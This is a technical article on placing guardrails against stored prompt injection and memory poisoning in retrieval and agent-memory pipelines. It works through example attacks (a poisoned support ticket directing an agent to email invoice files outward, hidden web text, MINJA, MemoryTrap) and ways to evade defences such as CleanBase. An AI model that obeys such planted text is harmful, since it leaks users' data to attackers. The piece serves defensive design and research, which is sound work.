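# Where to place guardrails against stored prompt injection: before text is stored or when it is read back

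## How stored text can carry instructions to a model

A large language model generates text in response to the text an application gives it. Besides the user's question, that text usually includes material from a store, such as an index of company documents, a record of what an assistant has learned about its user, a log, or a cache of earlier answers. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads rather than from the user, and it is a stored injection when that content stays in a store until a later request retrieves it. By then the attacker may no longer be involved, and the person making the request may have no connection with them.

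Developers try to stop such text with guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that pass, change, label or block text or actions. A guardrail against stored injection can run before the application saves the text or when the application reads it back. The placement affects which text the check can inspect and what information is available to it about how the application will use that text.

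### One support ticket, from submission to action

Suppose a software company takes fault reports through a web form. A customer writes that invoice exports fail in one browser and lists the steps to reproduce the fault. The ticket ends with what looks like a note from support staff, which says to handle export faults by emailing the account's latest invoice file to the diagnostics address below and closing the case. The address belongs to the sender, but a clerk skimming the queue would see a routine bug report.

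The ticket is invented but plausible. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) bases its own teaching example partly on known ticket-based attack patterns, and it treats how an injection is delivered and persists separately from how it is worded. That separation is useful here because, from now on, the ticket's position changes while its wording stays nearly the same.

When the ticket arrives, the application cuts it into chunks, passages short enough to index and retrieve separately. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near passages with similar meanings. The application saves the chunks and embeddings in a vector store, a database that can find the stored chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of any new piece of text. A write-side check belongs immediately before this save. It inspects the exact text to be stored, but can't take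 into account who will later request it or why.

A week later, a second customer asks the company's support agent why her invoice export fails. The agent is a language model with tools to search old tickets, open the customer's account and send email. The application embeds her question, fetches the chunks with the nearest embeddings, and places them in the prompt beside the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes a retriever R that picks from the knowledge base D the set D_q of k documents that best match the question q. The application joins the question and documents into an augmented query q′ = (q, D_q), and the generator G, typically a language model, produces the answer y = G(q′). The planted ticket ranks near the top because it describes the same fault in much the same words as the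 question. A read-side check runs between the fetch and the prompt. It can compare the chunk with the question and with the other chunks, but it has to run on every request.

The model now reads the company's instructions, the question and the old tickets, and proposes a call to the email tool with the customer's invoice file attached. An action-side check inspects that call before it runs. At this point, the ticket's wording matters less than the fact that the call would send a customer's file to an outside address.

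The remaining guardrail is the input filter, which checks what enters the model. Many applications run one on the user's message. Here that message is the second customer's harmless question, so the filter correctly passes it. A filter on the chat window doesn't check the ticket, which went from the web form to the vector store without any model reading it as a prompt. If a model had sorted the ticket into a category on arrival, an input filter could have flagged it. That would protect the store only if the flag came before the ticket was saved and could block the save.

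NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* is an early account of the same pattern, with a smaller example. An application answers questions about people's favourite books by searching a file with entries such as "Sonia Young liked Sherlock Holmes." The entries come from a form with a free-text field for the book title. Without breaking into the system, an attacker uses that field as the form allows and enters a sentence telling the model to ignore all other evidence because everyone's favourite book is *The Divine Comedy*. When someone asks about Sonia Young, the application adds both lines to the prompt and answers *The Divine Comedy*.

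NVIDIA's main advice was to sanitise whatever enters the store by limiting the length of entries, parsing and transforming them, looking for outlying embeddings, and restricting who may contribute. These are mostly checks made before text is stored, and they suit a field that should hold only a book title. A support ticket has to hold paragraphs of free prose, and legitimate tickets are full of imperatives ("restart the service, then try again"), so rules about length and format would remove very little. For loosely structured stores like this, NVIDIA could only advise developers to weigh the risk that everyone who ever had write access can address the model directly.

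### Why the model may follow the ticket

Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it in some of them. Telephone switches once took control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). A later standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases use parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. These queries keep commands and data separate, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains (Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*).

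A language model receives instructions and data together in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The application can put markers around the ticket and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and that instruction are also tokens in the sequence. Training can make a model tend to respect them, but nothing in the way the model works enforces this.

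In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents that a user uploads to an assistant, to make the assistant save a false memory about that user. Their main attack text began by imitating the marker that closes an uploaded document, so that the words after it looked like the user's own. The attack's success depended on the prompt layout as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted memory under a layout modelled on ChatGPT's, and fewer under layouts modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

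*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes detection, training and the marking of data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It prefers to call the model a confusable deputy, a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can manipulate into using them on the outsider's behalf. In the ticket example, the agent has permission to send email that the attacker lacks. According to IT Pro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. If that is right, designers should treat each check in this pipeline as lowering a probability, and they need to know which one.

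### False statements that contain no instruction

Stored text can do damage without telling the model to do anything. Suppose the ticket had ended, "The vendor's diagnostics address changed in March and is now the one below." This sentence contains no command, but an agent that accepts it may still send the file. Knowledge poisoning means planting false content that changes a model's answers or actions, with or without an explicit instruction.

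IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an attack on a travel assistant that the security company Forcepoint demonstrated. The attacker publishes a web page that looks like an emergency booking advisory and hides text in its code. A browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program extracts both the visible and the hidden text and passes it to the model without the original layout. The agent saves the planted statement as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the agent retrieves that statement and recommends the attacker's fake provider.

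A detector that looks for commands may find nothing in such a memory. To reject it, a check would need a way to test whether the statement is true, or an origin label recording that it came from an unknown web page. The two kinds of attack are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a memory that says the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. This is grammatically a statement about a preference, but it works as a standing order for an agent with file access.

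Text can change from an instruction to a plain statement when it is stored. In these attacks, the uploaded document contains an instruction to save a preference about the user, but the resulting memory contains only the preference. A scanner can therefore detect the injection in the document, but if it runs only on the memory, all it has to check is a plausible sentence about someone's habits.

### The chance of harm as a product of three factors

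For one planted text and one later request, the path through the pipeline gives a simple identity:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

A write-side check lowers the first factor. An input filter does too, but only if its result decides what the application saves. A read-side check that drops the passage lowers the second factor, provided that "retrieved" means the passage reaches the model. A read-side check that only labels the passage as untrusted affects the third factor, as does an action-side check.

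Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three. In one set of tests the planted memories aimed at agent actions, such as sending files somewhere, and the later request concerned a related subject. A separate model chose which memories were relevant to the request and passed them to the agent. With GPT-5.4 as the assistant, the system stored 81.0% of the planted memories, retrieved 90.1% of the stored ones, and acted on 86.3% of those:

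0.810 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.630

Out of every 100 attempts, 81 reached the store, 73 reached the agent and 63 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success even if the agent only tried to carry out the attacker's goal or asked for details it needed to do so. When the later request was unrelated to the planted memory, 79 reached the store, 11 reached the agent and 3 succeeded.

A hypothetical write-side check that stops nine in ten of the planted memories would cut the first factor to 0.081 and the product to 6.3%. A read-side or action-side check that stops nine in ten would produce the same 6.3%, so placement would not matter if the other two factors stayed the same. Often they won't. Write-side checks miss some kinds of attack more than others. The attacks they miss may be the most innocuous-looking ones, which could also be harder to catch when the text is read back.

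The factors already vary together in the results for unrelated requests. The relevance model passed on only 11 of the 79 stored memories, and the agent acted on 3 of the 11, or 27.3%. When the application placed every memory in the prompt, the agent acted on 13.9% of the poisoned ones, which gave an overall rate of 11%. Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated the overall rate for retrieval by embeddings, which fetched the poisoned memory every time. They used the 27.3% rate and got 21.6%. This estimate is probably too high, because the 27.3% comes from 11 memories that a relevance model had already selected as fitting the request.

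The second factor therefore depends a good deal on how the application retrieves text and on the attacker's wording. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add an "anchor", a run of topic words such as symptoms and treatments, to their planted text so that later questions about health will retrieve it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) starts from three plausible hypotheses: that a poisoned record is harder to surface when the store has many legitimate records on the same subject, that it is easier to surface when each request fetches more records, and that more "indication prompts", the attacker's cues that lead the agent to create the malicious record itself, raise the success rates of both the injection and the attack.

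There is a further complication, which is that an application writes a text once and may read it many times. Call the second and third factors r and a. If reads are independent of each other, the chance of at least one harmful action in n reads is

P(stored) × [1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ]

For GPT-5.4 and unrelated requests, r × a is about 0.038. One read gives the 3% above, and twenty reads give about 43%. For related requests, five reads bring the total to 81%, the share of planted memories that got stored. Halving that share would cut the total to about 40%. A read-side check that misses half the time at random would cut it only to about 74%, because the text is read five times. But if the check always gives the same result for the same text, it catches half the texts on every read, and the total again falls to about 40%. These figures assume for convenience that requests are independent, which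 real requests from one user will not be. Still, a per-request success rate can badly understate the chance that a stored text succeeds at least once over repeated reads.

### Reading published success rates

Many headline figures measure only one stage of an attack, while the end-to-end rate is the product of the rates at each stage. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives rates of up to 99.8% for writing poisoned memories and 60–89% for agent actions after retrieval. The end-to-end rates for agent actions on related requests range from 3.0% to 66.0%, depending on the model. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted on 100% of the poisoned memories it retrieved in the end-to-end analysis but had stored only 3 out of 100.

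Multiplying the best figures from a paper can also mislead. Tian and colleagues report retrieval success of up to 35.4% and attack success, given retrieval, of up to 76.6%, which multiply to 27%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists a joint rate of 35.6% for the same attack on the same memory system. That is slightly above the highest retrieval rate, so these numbers must come from different settings or versions of the experiment. Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates they tabulate keep each study's own protocol and denominator and cannot be compared directly.

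Shared stores also break the simple chain from write to retrieval to answer. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports each stage as a share of all attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the attacker's text entered memory in 80.4% of cases, reached the prompt in 55.7% and appeared in the answer in 49.8%, the expected decline. With GPT-5.6-terra, the figures were 21.9%, 30.2% and 26.7%, so there were more retrievals than writes, which cannot happen in a chain that follows a single record. In *SAFE-Mem*, all the cases write to one pooled store, and an answer can draw on similar text that another case left there. The paper gives this as the reason end-to-end success sometimes exceeds retrieval, and it may also explain why retrievals exceeded writes. Anyone measuring a shared store should therefore count harm from the store as a whole as well as trace individual records.

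Separate scores show where a defence works. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) records for every run whether the agent saved the planted fact and whether data went to the attacker's address in any session. A defence that lowers only the second score is blocking the action but leaving the poisoned fact in the store.

All these rates also assume that someone has already decided to attack, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. In November 2026, O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* had noted in August that published success rates came from idealised conditions. However, Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports of planted recommendations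 in realistic settings, and they tried some of their own attacks by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. The team had picked those cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack carries over to real products but does not give a general success rate.

### Filtering the input is different from filtering the store

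A model often writes the text that an application saves, and that text can differ completely from what entered the model. Filtering everything that enters the model therefore doesn't necessarily filter everything the application saves.

Some assistants leave memory to an external manager, a second model that reads conversations and decides what to keep. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the uploaded document. The attackers therefore asked the assistant to confirm in its reply that it had understood a certain fact about the user, and the manager extracted the fact from there. This extra step made the attack harder. For agent actions on GPT-5.4, 61.5% of planted memories were stored, compared with 97.0% when the assistant saved memories itself. Because the manager wrote the stored sentence in its own words, a filter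 on the document would have had to recognise the attack from quite different wording.

Pulipaka and colleagues add that such managers run in the background after the conversation, when the hostile content is already inside the system, and conclude that defences cannot act in real time. This is a good objection to relying on a filter over the live conversation, but it doesn't rule out a write-side check, which can hold the manager's output before it is saved.

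Even a memory system that copies conversations word for word stores more than the user's input. MemoryOS, the system that Tian and colleagues attack, saves each user message together with the model's answer, so a filter on user messages covers only half of the record. When a system stores summaries instead, an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact, as Lin and colleagues point out. They describe tests in which saved notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had.

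A web server commonly logs a request when it arrives, before the filter runs. Even if the filter blocks the request, the log still holds its text, which a model may read when an engineer later asks it to explain the day's errors. Security monitoring can also store hostile text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes audit logging that examines raw user input, retrieved passages and tool outputs for suspicious patterns, and a log that keeps what it examines will collect hostile text by design.

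### Who writes to each store, and who reads it

Before choosing where to put a check, a designer should list the application's stores and fill in the following table for each. The entries describe common arrangements, and a particular application may differ.

| Store | Who can write to it | How the text changes on the way in | Who reads it | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document index | Staff; customers, through tickets and forms; authors of any web page, wiki or code repository that the application collects | Software extracts plain text, including hidden text, and cuts it into chunks; the wording mostly survives | Any user whose question matches, through the model | Shapes the answer; in an agent, can prompt any tool call open to it |
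| Agent memory | The user; the model or a memory manager; indirectly, the author of anything the agent reads | A model often rewrites it as a short statement, which may sound more certain than the source | Later sessions; in shared designs, other users and subagents | The agent's tools, plus a lasting influence on what it takes the user to want |
| Conversation summary | Everyone whose text entered the conversation, including web pages and tool outputs | A model compresses it and may drop who said what | The same agent later on, or a person or agent who takes over the case | Usually the same tools as in the original conversation |
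| Log | Anyone who can send a request, including one that a filter blocks; tools whose output the application records | Little: added fields, cut-off lines, sometimes masking of private data | Engineers, monitoring software, models that diagnose faults | Potentially wide, if an operations agent can change live systems |
| Response cache | Whoever asked the original question; authors of the sources behind the answer | A model wrote the answer; the application files it under the question | Users who ask the same or a similar question | Often goes straight to the user with no new model call; may also feed an agent |

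Rows where strangers can write and a powerful agent reads deserve attention first. The ticket index is one. Agent memory can be another, even when only one user talks to the agent, because the agent also reads web pages, emails and shared files, and the people who write those can influence its memory indirectly. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a method he and his colleagues found for compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code's maker has since fixed the problem. One poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents, so a table that listed only the original user as a reader would have missed most of the exposure.

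What an agent has the power to do can matter as much as who can write the text it reads. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, agents that administered servers pursued the planted goal in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 5 of 54 for agents that handled social media.

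## Checking documents and memories before they are stored

A write-side check is useful only if it inspects the text as a model will later read it. For a document, the check must run after software has extracted and cleaned the text. For an agent's memory, it must cover both the sentence a model has just written and the material the model was reading when it wrote it.

### From the uploaded file to the index

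Suppose the fault report arrives as a saved web page. A person viewing it in a browser sees only the text that the page's styling displays, but ingestion software reads the underlying code and may also pick up white text on a white background, zero-size text, comments and image descriptions. The first step in checking the page is to extract its text with the same software and settings that feed the live index. A scanner that uses a different extractor can miss text that the live one picks up, and that text then enters the index unchecked.

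The application should then compare the extracted text with what a reader would see, for example by rendering the page as an image and running character recognition on it. This comparison could have exposed the hidden text in Forcepoint's attack on the travel assistant. Legitimate pages also hide menus and descriptions for screen readers, so hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack. But an instruction that appears only in the hidden text is a good reason to quarantine the file.

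The next step is to normalise characters, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows many spellings that look like the same word. A Cyrillic letter can replace a Latin one of the same shape, and invisible characters can sit between letters, so a search for a suspicious phrase finds nothing. Unicode's compatibility normalisation (NFKC) turns full-width letters and ligatures into ordinary ones, but it doesn't change Cyrillic lookalikes or remove zero-width spaces. The application therefore also needs a table of lookalikes and a rule for invisible characters. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, for instance in Persian spelling, so stripping them from the stored text can damage it. It is safer to make a separate, heavily normalised copy and scan both that copy and the version meant for storage.

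The application scans the whole document before cutting it into chunks, because an instruction can be split between two chunks. For example, one chunk of a ticket might end by announcing a new procedure for invoice faults, and the next might begin with the address to use. Neither chunk looks much like an instruction by itself, but the retriever may fetch both and place them side by side. Many detectors accept only a limited length of text, so the application scans the document in overlapping windows. If neighbouring windows share *o* tokens, any instruction of up to *o* tokens fits entirely in at least one window. The detector can still miss instructions that are longer or scattered over several pages.

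Scanning the chunks after a document is split can catch text that is harmful only without its context. For example, a security manual may introduce a sample attack with a warning, and the split may leave the warning in one chunk and the attack in the next. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes chunk size as a compromise, because large chunks disperse the model's attention and small ones break up the meaning. A team that changes the chunk size to improve its answers has to scan again, because the new chunks contain different stretches of text.

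The next step compares the new document with those already in the store. This can reveal several near-identical tickets about one question, or a new ticket whose diagnostics address contradicts the official manual. It is also the only step that might catch an instruction split between two tickets.

Finally, the application admits, quarantines or rejects the text. Quarantine is appropriate when the verdict is uncertain, the extractor can't read the file or the scan times out. If the application admitted text after a failed check, an attacker could get text stored by making the check fail. The application should label each admitted chunk with its origin, and it should embed and save exactly the version that passed. If a later step summarises or reformats that version, the result is new text and needs a new check.

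### Four kinds of detector for a single text

The simplest detectors search the raw text for patterns such as known phrases, long encoded strings, or imitations of the markers that separate parts of a prompt. They are fast and their results are easy to explain, but they miss paraphrases and translations, and phrase lists raise false alarms in a ticket queue full of legitimate instructions. Pattern matching works better for text that should never be stored, such as imitation prompt markers.

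Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For N tokens x₁ … x_N it is

exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Some attackers use a program to optimise their text token by token, which often produces gibberish with a very high perplexity. Fluent instructions and fluent lies score low, while part numbers and error traces score high even when there is no attack. Averaging also hides short strings. If a 500-token ticket contains 30 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 and the rest has a perplexity of 20, the whole ticket scores only about 25. The detector therefore has to score short windows of text rather than the whole document.

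A trained classifier scores how closely a window of text resembles labelled attacks. Most classifiers are small enough to run on every chunk, and they detect paraphrased attacks better than pattern matching does. They fail on attacks unlike those in their training data, and they can wrongly flag harmless text that contains instructions.

A general language model can also act as a judge. Its prompt can include the document's origin and a description of what the store should hold, so it can flag a payment instruction among fault reports even when the wording is ordinary. It costs more per document, and its verdict can depend on how the developer phrased the question. It also reads the hostile text, which an attacker can use to address the judge directly. The judge should have no tools, and the application should quarantine the document if the judge returns anything other than a well-formed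 verdict.

### CleanBase: looking for groups of similar documents

These detectors usually check one document at a time. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at relations between documents. Attackers often plant several texts aimed at one question so that more than one reaches the model. The retriever only fetches texts that are close to the question in the embedding space, so the planted texts tend to be close to each other too.

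CleanBase first embeds every document and links it to its k most similar documents, with k = 10 in the main tests and cosine similarity as the measure. It then takes a random half of the links, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and keeps only the links whose similarity exceeds

τ = μ + zσ, with z = 2.5

If μ were 0.70 and σ were 0.06, a link would need a similarity above 0.85 to be kept. Finally, CleanBase searches the remaining links for cliques, groups of at least three documents in which every pair is linked, and removes every document in them. CleanBase spares harmless documents mainly because of the threshold. When Jin and colleagues left it out in tests on two collections, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of the harmless documents.

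The full tests used nine attacks and six public collections, ranging from about 5,000 scientific documents to 5.4 million from Wikipedia. For comparison, Jin and colleagues ran two detectors that inspect documents one at a time: PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, and DataSentinel, a fine-tuned language model. The table gives averages over the six collections for five of the attacks.

| | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
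|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents flagged | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.6–1.9% |
| Missed: plain instruction | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| Missed: instruction with added override phrases | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Missed: PoisonedRAG, attacker doesn't know the retriever | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
| Missed: PoisonedRAG, attacker knows the retriever | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |
| Missed: Phantom | 29.4% | 99.2% | 16.5% |

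PoisonedRAG and Phantom are attacks on retrieval systems, and the text they plant need not contain an instruction. PoisonedRAG combines text that gets a document retrieved for a chosen question with text that steers the model towards a false answer. Phantom plants passages that several different questions can trigger. PromptGuard caught every document from the two earlier attacks, though it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones, but it missed about a third or more of the retrieval attacks. DataSentinel missed nearly all of them. Jin and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to such detectors analysing each document in isolation and often relying on an explicit instruction.

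Cleaning the database reduced attack success more when CleanBase detected more of the planted documents. On one Wikipedia collection, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6% when the attacker did not know the retriever. On another, where the attacker did know the retriever, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the planted documents and the success rate fell only from 91% to 73%.

CleanBase flagged 1.8% of that second collection, or about 48,000 harmless documents. Answer quality barely fell, because other documents repeated the same facts. The harm may be greater in a ticket index. When fifty customers report one outage, their tickets are near-duplicates, and CleanBase would probably treat them as a clique and remove the best evidence of the fault. Switching to a different embedding model also raised the miss rate for the simpler PoisonedRAG attack on the same collection from 9.6% to 92.6%,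 so teams should test the default settings on their own documents before adopting them.

Jin and colleagues also adapted PoisonedRAG to evade CleanBase. When another model paraphrased the planted documents to make them less alike, the average miss rate rose to 20.3%. An attacker who knew both CleanBase and the retrieval system could optimise each document to stay near the question but far from the other planted documents. CleanBase then missed 96.1% of them, and the attack succeeded in 37.3% of cases, compared with 38.7% with no defence.

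Geometry explains why this is possible. Two documents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a question can have a similarity as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28 with each other. Planted documents must resemble the question to be retrieved, which makes them somewhat similar to each other, but they don't have to be near-copies. Jin and colleagues count it in CleanBase's favour that evasion weakens the attack, which succeeded in 48.8% of undefended cases before it was adapted. That seems generous, because the informed attacker's success rate falls by about ten percentage points and the attacker then faces practically no defence.

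An attacker can also evade CleanBase by planting fewer documents. CleanBase detects only cliques of at least three, so it misses two planted documents and would miss the single ticket with the false diagnostics address. With no defense in place, planting two documents instead of five in a collection of financial texts lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, which many attackers would accept.

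CleanBase is designed to clean a finished collection before use, so it is also harder to apply to stores that grow daily. If planted tickets arrive one by one, the first two pass, because only the third completes a clique. An application that runs the comparison at each write must therefore be able to remove documents it has already admitted.

### Why the proposed memory needs its own check

The source needs its own scan because an instruction to save something may not appear in the saved memory. Checking the proposed memory too can catch claims that the source scan missed, or that the model inferred or assembled from several places.

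*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared between users, and sends only queries. The agent saves each query with the reasoning it wrote in response. The attacker's first queries include a cue that leads the agent from the subject of a future victim's question to the conclusion the attacker wants. Later queries shorten the cue step by step, until the saved record looks like a normal question followed by bad reasoning. A filter on the last query has little to detect, because the harmful text is in the agent's reasoning.

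The MINJA paper reports high success rates, but in January 2026 *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* criticised the test conditions as idealised. In a busy system, legitimate records compete with injected ones for retrieval, so MINJA is better evidence that the attack route exists than of how often it would succeed there.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, leave aside attackers who pose as users. Their attacker can only place text where an agent will read it, such as a web page or an email. They distinguish four channels through which such text becomes long-term memory:

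- Something the agent reads tells it to save a statement, and it does.
- The system prompt tells the agent to keep useful information, and the agent decides that the statement qualifies.
- The agent compresses its history when the context fills up or the session ends, and the statement survives in the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill, which includes a step the attacker supplied.

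Only attacks through the first channel need text that resembles a command. Through the second, the attacker can state a false company policy in the tone of a manual, or insert a record of a past task that "succeeded" by downloading a file from the attacker's server. Through the third, the attacker can repeat a claim in different words to make it look important enough to keep.

Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, a judge model checked whether the store contained the attacker's statement or a paraphrase. If it did, they made a related request in a new session, and the judge model checked whether the response reflected the planted statement.

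| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: effective later, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: effective later, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before compression | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
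| Planted step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES for plausible false facts. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES's looser rules about what to save and to the way it loads stored memories into every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. They recommend narrower saving rules as the simplest first defence. That is sensible, but the comparison can't show how much such rules would achieve alone, because the two agents differ in several ways.

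They then tried four existing detectors on the incoming text. The best, PromptArmor, uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as a judge. It caught 67.7% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable command patterns, but only 42.5% of those without. PIGuard, a small classifier, caught 38.3% overall. Retraining it on memory attacks raised its detection of attacks without command patterns from 18.3% to 46.7%, but slightly lowered its detection of those with them and increased its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks made it slightly worse.

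Dash and colleagues argue that defences belong on the write path rather than at the input. A false network policy looks like a real one when it arrives, and can be recognised as hostile only by comparing it with what the agent is authorised to store and act on. They propose tracking where each memory came from, filtering untrusted content out of summaries, and monitoring new entries before the agent uses them. The argument is persuasive, but their experiment shows only that detectors on incoming text miss many attacks. It doesn't measure how many of those attacks a check on the proposed record would have stopped, and all the results come from one model.

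The argument suggests two tests for a record before it is stored. If the record describes the user's wishes, the user's own messages should support it, so a preference based only on an uploaded file should fail. If the record adds a payment address, a login page or a standing permission, it should match something the organisation has approved. Ordinary facts about the world can't meet either test, and often an application can only save them with a label that identifies the page they came from.

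### Scanning documents and reading a model's activations

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a scanner that checks uploaded documents before the assistant reads them. They inserted one attack into each document at a random sentence boundary, using ten templates that try to plant a memory and ten for general prompt injection. An open-weight model then had to detect any injected instruction and quote the beginning and end of the passage, so that the application could remove it and keep the rest.

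The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9% of the attacks in each of three sets of documents. The smallest model tested detected 67.5% to 85.5%, depending on the set. No scanner flagged a harmless document. Gemma-4-26B also located the injected passage in 95.5% to 98.5% of cases, but a location counted as correct if it roughly matched the passage's true beginning and end. An application that cuts out the passage should therefore scan the remaining text, which could still contain part of the attack.

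These figures look far better than PromptArmor's 67.7%, but the tasks were different. The scanner looked for injected instructions from twenty fixed templates, while more than two-fifths of Dash and colleagues' cases were inconspicuous statements or records. Success on fixed templates also does not show how well the scanner would detect an attack that someone keeps rewording until it passes.

The second detector, an activation probe, uses a model's activations instead of judging the text directly. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it reads a document. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged these over the tokens and trained simple statistical classifiers to tell documents with an injection from clean ones, using only 125 distinct documents. Across six models, the best single-layer probes reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance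 that a randomly chosen injected document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It isn't a false positive rate, which depends on the alarm threshold the operator sets.

A probe could hold back a memory write as soon as the model has read a suspicious document. It needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary commercial interface can't run one. It also has to be fitted to each model. One simple method of transferring a probe between models gave an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. A better alignment between the two models raised it to 0.74–0.85.

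### Results for hardened prompts, before and after adaptation

Pulipaka and colleagues' success rates before and after adapting the attack are for another defence, which instructs the assistant not to save memories based on an uploaded document. Such instructions lower the chance of a write, but they aren't a guardrail in the sense used here because they rely on the main model to follow them. An optimisation program produced one version by repeatedly testing a prompt, having a model diagnose the failures and rewriting the prompt. Another version combined a short handwritten warning with markers around the document. To adapt the attack, the researchers ran the original attack search again with access to the defended prompt format.

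The table shows how often a planted memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances reached the store when the assistant saved memories itself.

| Model | No defence | Optimised prompt, original → adapted attack | Warning and markers, original → adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
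| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

On Kimi K2.6, adapting the attack removed most of the protection that the optimised prompt provided, but the warning and markers remained effective. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the warning and markers were weak even before the attack was adapted. The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, so it isn't the strongest possible attack, and a better search might raise the low figures.

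The optimised prompt and the warning alone hardly interfered with ordinary use. In 840 tests where a user directly asked an assistant to remember something, the assistant saved a memory in all but one. But none of those requests came with a document, so the tests did not cover whether the assistant would still save a detail from an uploaded file when the user asked it to.

### What the check can't know when the text arrives

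A check that runs before storage can't take into account the question that will later retrieve the text. For example, a customer may write that her invoices should go to her new accountant. This is true and useful for her account, but dangerous if another customer's question about invoices retrieves it. A filter that runs at retrieval can compare the text with the question and the account. Before storage, the application can at least record whose account the statement concerns.

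Plausible false statements are harder to catch because they must be checked against an independent source, such as the company's own list of approved addresses. A company can keep such lists for bank details, domains and phone numbers, but hardly for everything customers write about a product.

Text can also become harmful after it passes the check. A ticket may link to a page that is harmless when the ticket is scanned, and the page's owner can change it a month later. The stored link stays the same, so a check that runs only before storage will miss the change.

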